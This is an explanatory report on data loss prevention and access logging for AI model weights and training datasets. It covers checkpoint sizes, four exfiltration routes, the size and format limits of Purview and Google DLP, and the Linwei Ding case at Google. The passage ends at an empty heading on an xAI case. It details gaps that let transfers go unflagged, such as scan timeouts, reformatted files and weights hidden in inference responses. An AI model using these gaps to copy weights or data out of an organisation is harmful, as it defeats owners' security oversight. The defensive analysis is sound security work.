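# Data loss prevention and access logging for model checkpoints and training datasets

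## What leaves, by which routes, and what is recorded

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects files or transfers and logs, warns about or blocks those that match a rule. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* page, which credits its definition to the US standards body NIST, uses the term more broadly, for all the "strategies and programs" that protect an institution's sensitive data. An access log records who or what read, copied or changed a file, and when. Both are common corporate security tools. Organisations that build AI can also apply them to trained models and training data, which are far larger files than a patient record or a contract.

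A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) compared a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data out of an organisation's control without authorisation.

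### Checkpoints and datasets as files

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. The size of the weights is the number of parameters (learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB.

Published file sizes fit this rule. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models in 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for these models, gives exact parameter counts beside file sizes. The largest model has 379.167 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to 758.3 GB, and its listed size is 758 GB. The five smaller models also fit, down to one with 1.078 billion parameters and a listed size of 2.2 GB.

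Two bytes per parameter is only a convention, though. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 TB at two bytes each. According to the *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, the company stores the weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte per parameter. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page where a user offers a converted copy, lists the original release as 96 files totalling about 1.55 TB. That is consistent with the format: 2.72 trillion parameters at half a byte take up 1.36 TB, and the remaining 0.08 trillion at two bytes add 0.16 TB. Rounded counts and the scale factors stored with the 4-bit numbers can account for the small remainder. An alarm tuned to a 5.6 TB copy would have been wrong by a factor of more than three. The K2 Team published 23 reduced-precision builds alongside its full weights,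 so one organisation may well hold the same model in several sizes, and a defender has to plan for the smallest usable copy.

Checkpoints that can resume training are much bigger than the weights alone. They also store the running figures that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, keeps for every parameter. With the widely used Adam optimiser, these are an average of recent gradients (the corrections calculated at each training step) and an average of their squares, each stored in four bytes. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for a full snapshot: two for the working weights, and 12 for the two averages and a more precise master copy of the weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) counts 12, because its software rebuilds the two-byte working copy on loading and so does not need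 to save it. In the same paper, a measured checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters took up 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB), about six times what the weights alone would need at two bytes each.

| File | Parameters | Size | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K2-Horizon model, weights | 379 billion | 758 GB | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3, weights, mostly 4-bit | 2.8 trillion | 1.55 TB | 0.55 |
| Resumable checkpoint measured by Tao and colleagues | 167 billion | 2.0 TB | 12 |
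| Resumable checkpoint in a benchmark by MLCommons | 1 trillion | 15 TB | 15 |

The last row comes from a storage benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Optimiser state makes up 13.2 of the 15 TB. That total is approximate, since MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page lists 18 TB for the same case.

Someone copying a model needs the optimiser state only to continue training it, and including it means moving several times as much data. Developers often save checkpoints both with and without it. The training run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saved a full checkpoint of 923 GB and, separately, weights of about 225 GB for serving and evaluation. To save time, the run wrote the full checkpoint to a drive inside the training machine instead of the shared file system. A log kept by the shared file system would therefore have no record of that checkpoint.

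A large checkpoint is also rarely one file. In the software that Tao and colleagues describe, many machines each write their own chunks, with a label giving each chunk's place in the whole. The MLCommons benchmark splits its trillion-parameter checkpoint among 1,024 processes, each of which writes one or more files ranging from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. A complete copy therefore appears in the log as a long run of medium-sized reads, which someone has to add up to see the total.

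Those reads and writes also occur amid heavy traffic. Training clusters fail often, so operators save checkpoints frequently. Meta reported 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 processors. From this, MLCommons estimates 155 checkpoints a day for a cluster of that size, assuming about 20 saves between failures. For 100,000 processors, it estimates 967 a day, or one every minute and a half. At 15 TB each, those checkpoints add up to more than 14 petabytes of writes a day, and a stolen 2 TB set of weights would equal about one part in 7,000 of that. Raw volume is therefore nearly useless as a warning sign inside the cluster, but it is informative at the boundary, where much less data needs to cross.

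Training datasets are of the same order of magnitude in size as model checkpoints. The K2 Team released 21.6 TB in five named datasets, ranging from 159 GB (worked examples for instruction following) to 8.37 TB. Part of a dataset is still usable, whereas part of a model's weights is of little use to anyone who wants to run the model. The small, expensive parts of a dataset (human ratings, hand-built tasks) may be the ones most worth taking, and a threshold set in terabytes would miss them.

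### Four routes out

Weights are in one respect easy to guard, because they are files in well-defined places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and memory. The earlier RAND work listed five places where weights are found: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. RAND also expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Both points are sound, but they help only if the system that handles the transfer keeps a record, and which system that is depends on the route.

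An employee with legitimate access can download a file to a staff laptop and then move it to a personal account or an external drive. RAND's benchmark for the second of its five security levels rules out that download for weights, since it requires organisations to keep them on servers only, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this rule with removing whole categories of attack. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest of those levels, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, and expected developers to scale this back. Datasets, code and documents are harder to keep off laptops altogether. DLP software on the endpoint (a laptop, workstation or phone) is best placed to record the file being moved off the laptop, because it runs on that machine. However, a weights file contains only numbers, which give the software's content rules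 little to match. The storage system's log records only the earlier download, which may look like the employee's normal work.

A direct copy from cloud storage can move data from one data centre to another without passing through a laptop, where endpoint software could inspect it. Most checkpoints and datasets sit in object storage, where programs fetch each file by name over the network. Anyone with a valid credential can fetch them, whether an engineer, an automated job or an intruder with a stolen key. The storage service's access log records these reads only if the owner had already switched on logging of individual reads. A data catalogue, which lists an organisation's datasets and models, grants access to them and records the requests it handles, may also show who asked for a dataset and who approved the request. It does not record reads that went straight to storage.

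Some copies leave with permission. A developer may install a model on a customer's premises, or give a contractor a dataset to label. The owner's records then show only the authorised delivery. Any later copying appears in the recipient's logs, if the recipient keeps them, and the owner may learn of it only when the recipient reports it or the files turn up in public. With much training data, other parties already hold copies before the developer acquires it. RAND left datasets out of its study partly because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of them.

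The remaining route is through the inference server, the machine that holds the weights and produces the model's answers for users. It cannot be sealed off because it has to send those answers out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that often hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of a provider's data centres, and warns that an intruder who controls an inference server could hide weights in its responses. The storage log would show only that the server loaded the weights at startup, as it always does, and the server's own logs cannot be relied on once an intruder controls the machine. Any reliable record therefore has to come from equipment outside the server, such as a network gateway that records how many bytes are sent and where, or a separate system that stores and checks the responses.

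### Four jobs of a control

"Monitoring" can mean at least four things: blocking a transfer, raising an alarm while it runs, reconstructing it afterwards, and proving who did it. A control that does one of these well can be useless for another, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion about what a company "could have detected".

A transfer has to be blocked before enough of the data has left, which usually means blocking it automatically rather than waiting for a person. A DLP rule can do this for a file type or a destination. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network or data centre in a given time, is cruder because it ignores what the data are and who is sending them. It slows a theft but may not prevent it. RAND places hardware-enforced limits on output rate at its fourth security level, which is aimed at the standard operations of leading state-sponsored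 groups. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some of that disagreement presumably arose because the experts had different systems in mind. A server that sends out text needs far less bandwidth than a research cluster whose staff move checkpoints all day.

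An alarm leaves the decision to a person, so it can be wrong slightly more often than an automatic block. It usually relies on a volume threshold, a quantity of data per user, machine or period above which the system alerts someone. The same threshold can also be used to block the transfer. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags, matters because routine checkpointing is so frequent. If a detector examined each of the 967 daily saves in the MLCommons estimate and misjudged one per cent of them, staff would get nearly ten false alarms a day. Speed matters as much, because 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If an analyst doesn't open the alert until the next morning, it is too late to stop the transfer, and the alert can only start an investigation.

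Investigators depend on access logs, which can be useful even if nobody was watching when the files were copied. The log must already exist, go back far enough, and show which files were taken. An entry showing only that an account read from the checkpoint store doesn't establish whether a whole model left or just a few chunks of one. Even with a perfect log, the detection delay, which is the time between the first unauthorised copy and the organisation learning of it, can be very long. Often nobody searches the log until something outside it, such as a tip or a public leak, gives them a reason to.

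An access log typically identifies an account, a key or a machine, so proving who was responsible takes further evidence that colleagues did not share the account, that no intruder had stolen the key and that nobody edited the log. RAND's fourth level lists hardware protection for monitoring logs separately from the system that raises alerts from them. This makes sense because an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the log entry. The number of people with access also matters, because it determines how far a log entry under a shared account narrows the list of suspects. In discussing prevention, some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

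## How content inspection software handles a model file

DLP software was designed mainly for documents, and a checkpoint is a very different kind of file. Two widely used examples are Microsoft Purview and Google Workspace DLP. Purview covers Windows and Mac computers as well as Microsoft's email and file-sharing services. Google's product covers Gmail, Google Drive and Google Chat, and a paid service, Chrome Enterprise Premium, extends it to uploads and downloads in Chrome.

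### From transfer to decision

Both products follow roughly the same steps. The software intercepts a transfer, identifies the file's type, extracts whatever text it can, compares that text with patterns or fingerprints, and takes the action an administrator has chosen for a match. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a known file or passage, which lets the software recognise the original without storing a copy.

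The products differ most in the first step. Purview runs a program on each computer that watches for particular actions. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists browser uploads, copies to a USB drive or network share, and Bluetooth transfers among them. Chrome can hold an upload until the scan finishes. Google Drive scans a file when it is changed, not when it is shared, according to Google's *DLP for Drive FAQ*. Scanning can take hours or more than a day, according to *About DLP for Drive*, so a rule on Drive may take effect only after someone outside has opened the file.

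Most matching relies on regular expressions, which are templates for strings of characters. A template for payment cards matches a run of about 16 digits, and the software may then check whether the last digit fits the others. Google also uses the surrounding content to estimate how likely a match is to be real, but it tells customers that it can't guarantee detection. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to require two matches to be within 1,000 characters of each other. Google's *New data loss prevention capabilities for file attachments and proximity conditions* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce false positives.

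If a rule matches, Purview can log the event, block the transfer, or block it but let the user override the block. Drive can log the event, warn the user, stop external sharing, or disable downloading, printing and copying.

### Limits on type and size

Developers commonly publish weights in the safetensors format, which is missing from both Microsoft's list of monitored file types for computers and Google's list for Drive. Microsoft's list has about 50 extensions and may be out of date, since Microsoft's *Enhanced content extraction and file type coverage for DLP on Windows devices* (2024) announced an increase from about 40 types to more than 100. Microsoft marked the same change for Macs as launched in January 2026. A defender should therefore check the current list, but adding safetensors would achieve little because model files are far too large for either product to scan.

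The limits below come mainly from Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* and Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits*.

| | Purview on computers | Google Workspace DLP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest file scanned | 64 MB, or 256 MB if compressed | 50 MB, or 25 MB in Gmail |
| Text examined per file | 4 MB | First 10 MB |
| Archives | Opens common types, including ZIP, 7z and TAR | Opens common types; scans up to 1,000 files in a ZIP |
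| Password-protected files | A rule can match them as protected or unscannable | No content scan; in Chrome, the administrator chooses to allow or block them |
| Files above the size limit | A rule can match them as unscannable | Checks name, type, size and similar details only |

These limits change over time. An older Google help page, *Stop data loss with DLP*, put the limit for Drive at 1 MB of text. Purview's limits also vary by location, with 4 MB of extracted text allowed on computers and 2 MB generally. Other makers set limits of the same order. Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing* gives a default of 50 MB, or 250 MB on a more expensive plan, and above the limit its software applies only rules about name, extension and size. A 140 GB model is 560 times the size of the 250 MB limit.

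### When a scan cannot finish

When a file is too large or unreadable to inspect, the software must either let it through or block it. Vendors mostly leave that choice to the administrator. Google's *Set Chrome Enterprise connector policies for Chrome Enterprise Premium* describes one setting that allows or blocks files over 50 MB and password-protected files, and another that blocks an upload if the scan fails, for example because of a network error.

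An administrator can set a deadline, in seconds, for Chrome's upload scans so that staff don't wait too long. According to Google's *Set up timeout deadlines for DLP & malware scans*, if a scan misses the deadline, Google's servers signal Chrome to allow the upload and then finish the scan in the background. The setting that blocks uploads when a scan fails does not seem to cover this case, because Chrome has received a normal "allow" response. The log may later contain a "blocked" entry for a file that the user did upload, so an investigator can't treat such an entry as proof that the file stayed inside the organization.

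Purview distinguishes a file it could not scan at all from one it scanned only in part, and a rule can act on either. Purview can also hold a transfer until it has evaluated the file, which Microsoft calls just-in-time protection. This feature covers only monitored files and blocks an action only if an existing rule would block it. The administrator chooses what happens if the evaluation never completes. In 2026, Microsoft added conditions for timeouts and other scan errors to its email service, but they are off until a customer opts in.

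### A 140 GB model in safetensors

Suppose a developer saves a 140 GB model (70 billion parameters at two bytes each) as 30 safetensors files, or shards, of about 4.7 GB each. Each shard is more than 70 times Purview's limit for an uncompressed file and more than 90 times Google's, so neither product would read any of the model.

Reading a model file as text would not help content inspection software much. According to Hugging Face's published specification, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows as plain text in JSON (a common format for structured data), and the rest of the file is numbers stored as raw bytes rather than readable digits. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, the weight 0.02 is stored as the bytes A4 and 3C in hexadecimal. In plain text, A4 is not a standard character and 3C is "<".

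A card-number rule therefore has nothing to match. If every byte were random, the chance that 16 in a row would all be digits is (10/256)^16, or about 3 in 10^23. Across 140 billion starting positions, the expected number of such runs is about four trillionths. Rules for source code look for words and punctuation, and they would produce some false matches on very short words, since a given four-letter word should occur about 33 times in 140 GB of random bytes. Real weights aren't random bytes, so these figures are rough, but the reasoning holds for any rule that looks for text.

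The header is more informative. It has an entry for each tensor, or block of numbers, giving its name, number format, shape and position in the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the name "h.10.ln_1.weight", a format of four bytes per number, and a shape of 768. Its start and end positions are 3,072 bytes apart, which is 768 times four. From all the entries, anyone can work out the number of layers, their width and the total parameter count. If the model has 700 tensors and each entry takes about 100 bytes, the headers total about 70 KB, or one part in two million of the whole.

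A purpose-built tool could read those few kilobytes and recognise that a large language model was leaving, without scanning the rest. Identifying whose model it was would be harder. If a company has fine-tuned a public model (trained it further), the result will usually have the same tensor names and shapes as every other model fine-tuned from it. An unreleased architecture might stand out. A developer could also write its own identifier into the header's optional notes, although converting the model to another format may discard them.

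### Exact hashes and altered copies

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different value. When a user copies an audited file to a USB drive, Purview records the file's name, size, path, and SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes, along with the drive's serial number. If the company keeps a list of hashes for its own checkpoints, an investigator can check the recorded hashes against it and show that the copied file was identical to a particular shard, which is much better evidence than a matching file name.

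The list matches no other files, though. Every hash changes when developers save the same model in shards of a different size, store the weights at lower precision or train for one more step, all of which they do routinely. The K2 Team's 23 reduced-precision builds would each need their own entries, and a team that saves hundreds of checkpoints a day would have to add to the list continually.

Software from Forcepoint, another DLP vendor, extracts no content from some files over 100 MB and checks only their name, size and a fingerprint. Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* describes the fingerprint as based on the first and last 5 MB, so checking a 4.7 GB shard on a laptop is practical. The fingerprint must still match exactly, so it has the same weakness as a full hash.

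Recognising an altered copy would require comparing the weights themselves. Rounding a model's weights to four bits leaves most of them close to their old values, so matching tensors from the two versions should correlate strongly, whereas tensors from separately trained models should not. The conditions that Microsoft and Google list include no such comparison. It would also need both sets of weights in one place, so it is better suited to investigating a copy that has already surfaced than to screening uploads as they happen. Marks that a developer places in the weights to trace a leak are also better suited to investigation.

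### A training dataset of plain text

Inspection is more likely to work on text. Suppose the file is a 40 MB collection of prompts, model answers and human ratings, saved as .txt or .json. Both makers list these types, and the file is below both size limits. Google would examine the first 10 MB, a quarter of the file, and Purview on a computer would examine 4 MB, a tenth of it. Purview would then mark the scan as incomplete, which a rule can treat as a reason to block.

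Ready-made rules for personal or financial data work poorly on such a file. They may find the raters' email addresses, but they would miss a set of hand-written mathematics problems, which contains no card numbers or medical terms, however expensive it was to produce. Text collected from the web contains plenty of addresses, phone numbers and code, so the rules would raise alarms over material that anyone can download. A pattern specific to the organisation works better, such as a project codename or a string that no other document contains. If the developer puts that string in the first lines of every file, it falls within the portion that both products read.

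Two common dataset formats, Parquet (compressed tables) and JSONL (one record per line), are missing from both published lists. Microsoft does list Parquet for a separate scanner in its data-cataloguing service. That scanner examines stored data, so it can help staff decide which datasets need protection, but it doesn't intercept transfers. Size is also a limit, because a content scan on a laptop won't get through a dataset of several terabytes.

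Text rules also depend on the text staying in a recognisable form. Google did not notice when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, uploaded reformatted copies of its internal documents.

### Rules that do not depend on the contents

An administrator can instead write rules based on a file's type, size, company-assigned label, source and destination. These rules work on files of any size, but they are imprecise because they do not inspect the contents and so treat a public model and a secret one alike.

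**File type.** Purview can restrict files by extension without reading them. In Microsoft's *Help protect against sharing of a defined set of unsupported files*, the administrator puts the extensions in a group and attaches it to a rule for documents that the software could not scan. The rule can then block copies to USB drives and network shares, and uploads to restricted sites. The safetensors extension belongs in this group, particularly because Microsoft plans to limit its ordinary extension condition to scannable types from mid-December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Endpoint Data Loss Prevention now supports a pre‑curated file extension list* (2026). Existing rules keep working until someone edits them. A defender needs a second rule for files that Purview supports but fails to scan, such as an oversized archive, and Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention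 fails to scan* describes one.

The unsupported-files rule burdens machine learning staff, who download and share public models in the same format every day. Microsoft does not let an administrator narrow the rule with a further condition, such as a minimum size, so a tiny test model would trigger it just as the company's best model would. Blocking .json files to protect datasets is even riskier, because ordinary programs open them in the background, and Microsoft warns that those programs may stop working properly. Administrators can also apply one rule to every unsupported file type, with a list of exceptions, but Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention doesn't scan* advises customers to test it outside their live systems first.

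**Size.** A size rule suits weights well, because few office files exceed a gigabyte. Purview offers a minimum-size condition on computers, in email and in its file-sharing services, and Google lists blocking downloads by size as an example of a Chrome rule. A Chrome rule that blocked files over 50 MB would stop all 30 shards, but also meeting recordings, software installers and large presentations. A 1 GB threshold would disrupt ordinary work much less and still stop the shards. Neither threshold would stop the 40 MB file of ratings.

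Too many alerts can also be a problem. Google sends at most 50 alerts per rule per day for Drive. If each of the 30 shards triggered one, a single model would use up more than half the limit, and a loosely written rule could reach it before anything important happened.

A **sensitivity label** is a tag such as "confidential" that is attached to a file or stored separately by the file-sharing service. Both products accept labels as conditions, so a rule can block a model labelled confidential and allow one labelled public. Labels are therefore the most precise option for large binary files, if the labels are correct. Purview fully supports its check for missing labels only on Office and PDF files. For other file types, Microsoft offers a Windows feature that lets staff work with a labelled file unencrypted and automatically encrypts it before it leaves the computer.

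However, training software that writes a checkpoint every few minutes won't apply the labels unless engineers build that in. The rule blocks nothing if they forget, and it blocks legitimate deliveries to customers and partners if they label everything as secret to be safe. Encryption adds another burden because authorised recipients need working access to the keys.

Another of Google's example rules blocks downloads from a particular web address, and a company could apply the same rule to the web page of its checkpoint store. This would help enforce RAND's benchmark of keeping weights only on servers, and the software would not need to recognise a model file. Engineers could no longer download a small model to test on their own machines, so the company would have to give them somewhere else to test it. The rule applies only in Chrome, but other programs can also reach cloud storage. On computers,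 Purview does not monitor some system and application folders by default, so an administrator should check that no approved tool keeps models in them.

The software has a larger gap in the machines it covers. Microsoft lists Windows, Windows Server and macOS as supported systems for Purview's program, but training clusters generally run Linux.

**Permitted destination.** The last option is to approve a short list of places where sensitive files may go. Purview can restrict uploads by web domain and can allow only designated USB drives, such as those a company uses for backups. Chrome rules can refer to categories of website. A destination rule does not depend on the file's format, so it would apply to a reduced-precision copy as well as the original, as long as something else, such as a label or type, has marked the file as sensitive.

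Purview's domain list applies only to uploads through Microsoft Edge, or through Chrome or Firefox with Microsoft's extension installed. Engineers often move large files with command-line programs, so the company needs a network control for those transfers. Purview records uploads to approved domains but raises no alert, and if staff have both company and personal accounts at the same domain, the domain name doesn't show which account received the file. A strict list avoids some of these problems but leads to frequent requests for exceptions, because research teams work with universities, cloud providers, data suppliers and customers, and each new partner is blocked until an administrator adds its domain.

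## Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but the company did not learn of them until late December 2023, 587 days after the first. Google's security staff testified at his jury trial, so the public record is unusually detailed about what the logs contained and when anyone read them.

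The files were documents about hardware and software, not model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets among them into seven categories, covering Google's own AI chips, its systems built from purchased graphics processors, the software that coordinates both, and a custom network card. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, that is 14 GB over a year, or a tenth of a single 140 GB model. The average file would be about 11 MB, so an alarm for files over a gigabyte would not have gone off.

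### The controls Google had

According to the indictment, Google's DLP system monitored and logged "certain data transfers" to and from its network, and the company logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Every device had to be identified and authenticated before joining the corporate network, and staff needed a second proof of identity to log in.

Google also kept a database of badge scans, login records and IP addresses, which show roughly where a person is connecting from. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked it for signs of malicious activity. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling in certain countries, including China.

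This is a strong list, but prosecutors had a reason to make it look that way. US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so they had to argue that Google did. The indictment describes how the controls were meant to work but gives no figures for how often they did. Some of the controls were also irrelevant to an insider. Ding was using his own work laptop and account, with access that his job entitled him to, so device authentication would not have blocked him.

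### 587 days

Most of the dates below come from the indictment, which gives several of them as approximate.

| Date | Days since first upload | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | 0 | Ding starts uploading files to a personal account |
| 2 May 2023 | 346 | Last upload in this series |
| 2 December 2023 | 560 | Ding, in China, uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | 566 | A Google investigator questions Ding, who signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
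| 26 December 2023 | 584 | Ding resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | 587 | Google learns of Ding's Chinese company, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | 595 | The FBI searches Ding's home, the day before his flight to Beijing |

The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reports that Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 over the first three months. Before uploading the files, he moved the text into another format, which, according to the indictment, helped him avoid immediate detection.

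Ding's December 2023 upload was much smaller, at 66 files, but Google noticed it within six days. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. So Google reacted to personnel data after missing a year of uploads of chip documentation. One would expect this from ready-made content rules, although The Wire China does not identify the rule or tool that picked up the files.

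Google's next warning came in late December, when someone outside the company, still unidentified, reported that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. Google suspended his network access about an hour later. Investigators then reviewed his activity logs and found the earlier uploads. Many of the file names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips.

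The file names are probably the most awkward detail for Google, because a rule could have flagged uploads to personal accounts with chip codenames in their file names, without inspecting their contents. It would have raised some false alarms, since engineers put codenames in all sorts of files, but far fewer of those files should be going to a personal account.

At the trial, Google's security officials blamed the quantity of data. The company's monitoring of staff computers captures about 3 trillion data points a day on average, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion events over the 346 days of Ding's first series, and his 1,255 documents would be fewer than one in a million of them. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms a day.

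Nobody can read a log of that size from end to end. Once Google had a name to search for, it found the uploads at about the same time as it received the tip. For almost all of the 587 days, therefore, the records existed but nobody had a reason to look at them. (xAI, another AI developer, puts its own delay in a later case at 17 days.) Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That seems harsh if applied to any single missed event among six million, but fairer if applied to the pattern, because software can add up events by person and destination, and few employees can have sent 129 work documents to a personal account in one day.

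Google missed another chance in August 2023, four months before the tip arrived. Ding uploaded a product demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. Three days later, an executive at MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that ran the conference, opened it. The activity logs from Ding's work computer recorded both events, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

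Google did keep its logs long enough for the search in December 2023 to cover the previous 19 months. If Google had deleted entries after a year, the search would have missed the files that Ding uploaded in the summer of 2022, including 55 that prosecutors called trade secrets.

### The signed deletion statement

On 8 December 2023 Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video about the 66 files. Ding replied that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, which stated that he had searched his devices, accounts and documents for non-public information from his job and had permanently deleted every copy.

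The statement was false. When the FBI obtained the contents of Ding's accounts five weeks later, the first account still held more than 1,000 of the files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding also downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement.

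An employer normally can't look inside an employee's personal account, so a signed statement may be the best it can get without going to court. The statement has some legal value, because someone who signed it can hardly claim later to have misunderstood the rules. But it is reliable evidence that the copies are gone only if the employee is honest, which is already in question.

However, Google could have checked part of the statement against its own records. If Fuller's team had searched Ding's upload history on 8 December, it would presumably have found what the company found three weeks later. Detection would still have taken 566 days, too late to prevent the original uploads. But the search would have come before Ding copied the files to his own computer, and six days before he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

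Google also left Ding's laptop working when it suspended his network access overnight. On the morning of 29 December, he came to the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and then deleted thousands of files from the laptop in bulk. Google locked the machine remotely about half an hour later. Investigators knew what he had done because the activity log recorded the deletions. Even so, a company that wants to preserve evidence should lock the laptop when it suspends the account.

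### The badge scans

While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his California office on December 4, 6 and 8. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as Ding's former intern. The last scan was on the day of the video call, which took place at 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he did not think Ding was in the office.

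The badge records alone showed normal attendance. But Google's location check, the "Impossible Location Signal", compared badge records with network connections and was designed to find conflicts such as a badge in California and a laptop in China. In principle, the scans should have made Ding easier to catch, because an unused badge would have given the check nothing to compare. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The automatic limits on access from China also did not prevent the upload of 2 December.

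The intern's testimony suggests one possible reason. She told the court that colleagues fairly often scanned each other's badges once Google began requiring staff to come back to the office in 2023. If so, many badge records were wrong for reasons unrelated to theft. Analysts who see mostly harmless mismatches may start to discount them, and a stricter setting would produce more of them. This is a guess about Google, but any check of this kind has the same weakness, because a scan doesn't show who was carrying the badge.

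On or about 29 December, investigators watched camera footage from the building's entrance and saw the colleague scan Ding's badge. The footage was more reliable than the badge log, but someone had to watch it, and Google did so only once it suspected Ding.

### The defence and the verdict

Ding's lawyers did not dispute that he had copied the material. They argued that he had taken personal notes to help him remember his work, and that looking for a way to leave a large company while still employed there is common in Silicon Valley and not a crime. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system from the documents.

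The defence also denied that the 105 documents at issue were trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, and some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports the defence's claim that Google had also marked plainly non-confidential material as confidential, including a picture of a cartoon. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, and that he had uploaded more of them when potential investors asked for technical detail.

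The argument about access is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' allegation in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Whatever its legal weight, the argument matters for detection. If 160,000 people can open a document, a log entry showing that one of them did is no reason for suspicion. Inconsistent labels would also weaken any DLP rule that relied on them.

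On 29 January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him on the "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

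Dates were central to that second ruling. The trade secret uploads ended in the spring of 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. By then, Chhabria wrote in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". An upload log could show when Ding uploaded each file but not why. For evidence of his motives, prosecutors had to rely on chat messages, investor presentations and a job-scheme application, most of which Google never held.

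On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

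## The files xAI says Xuechen Li copied

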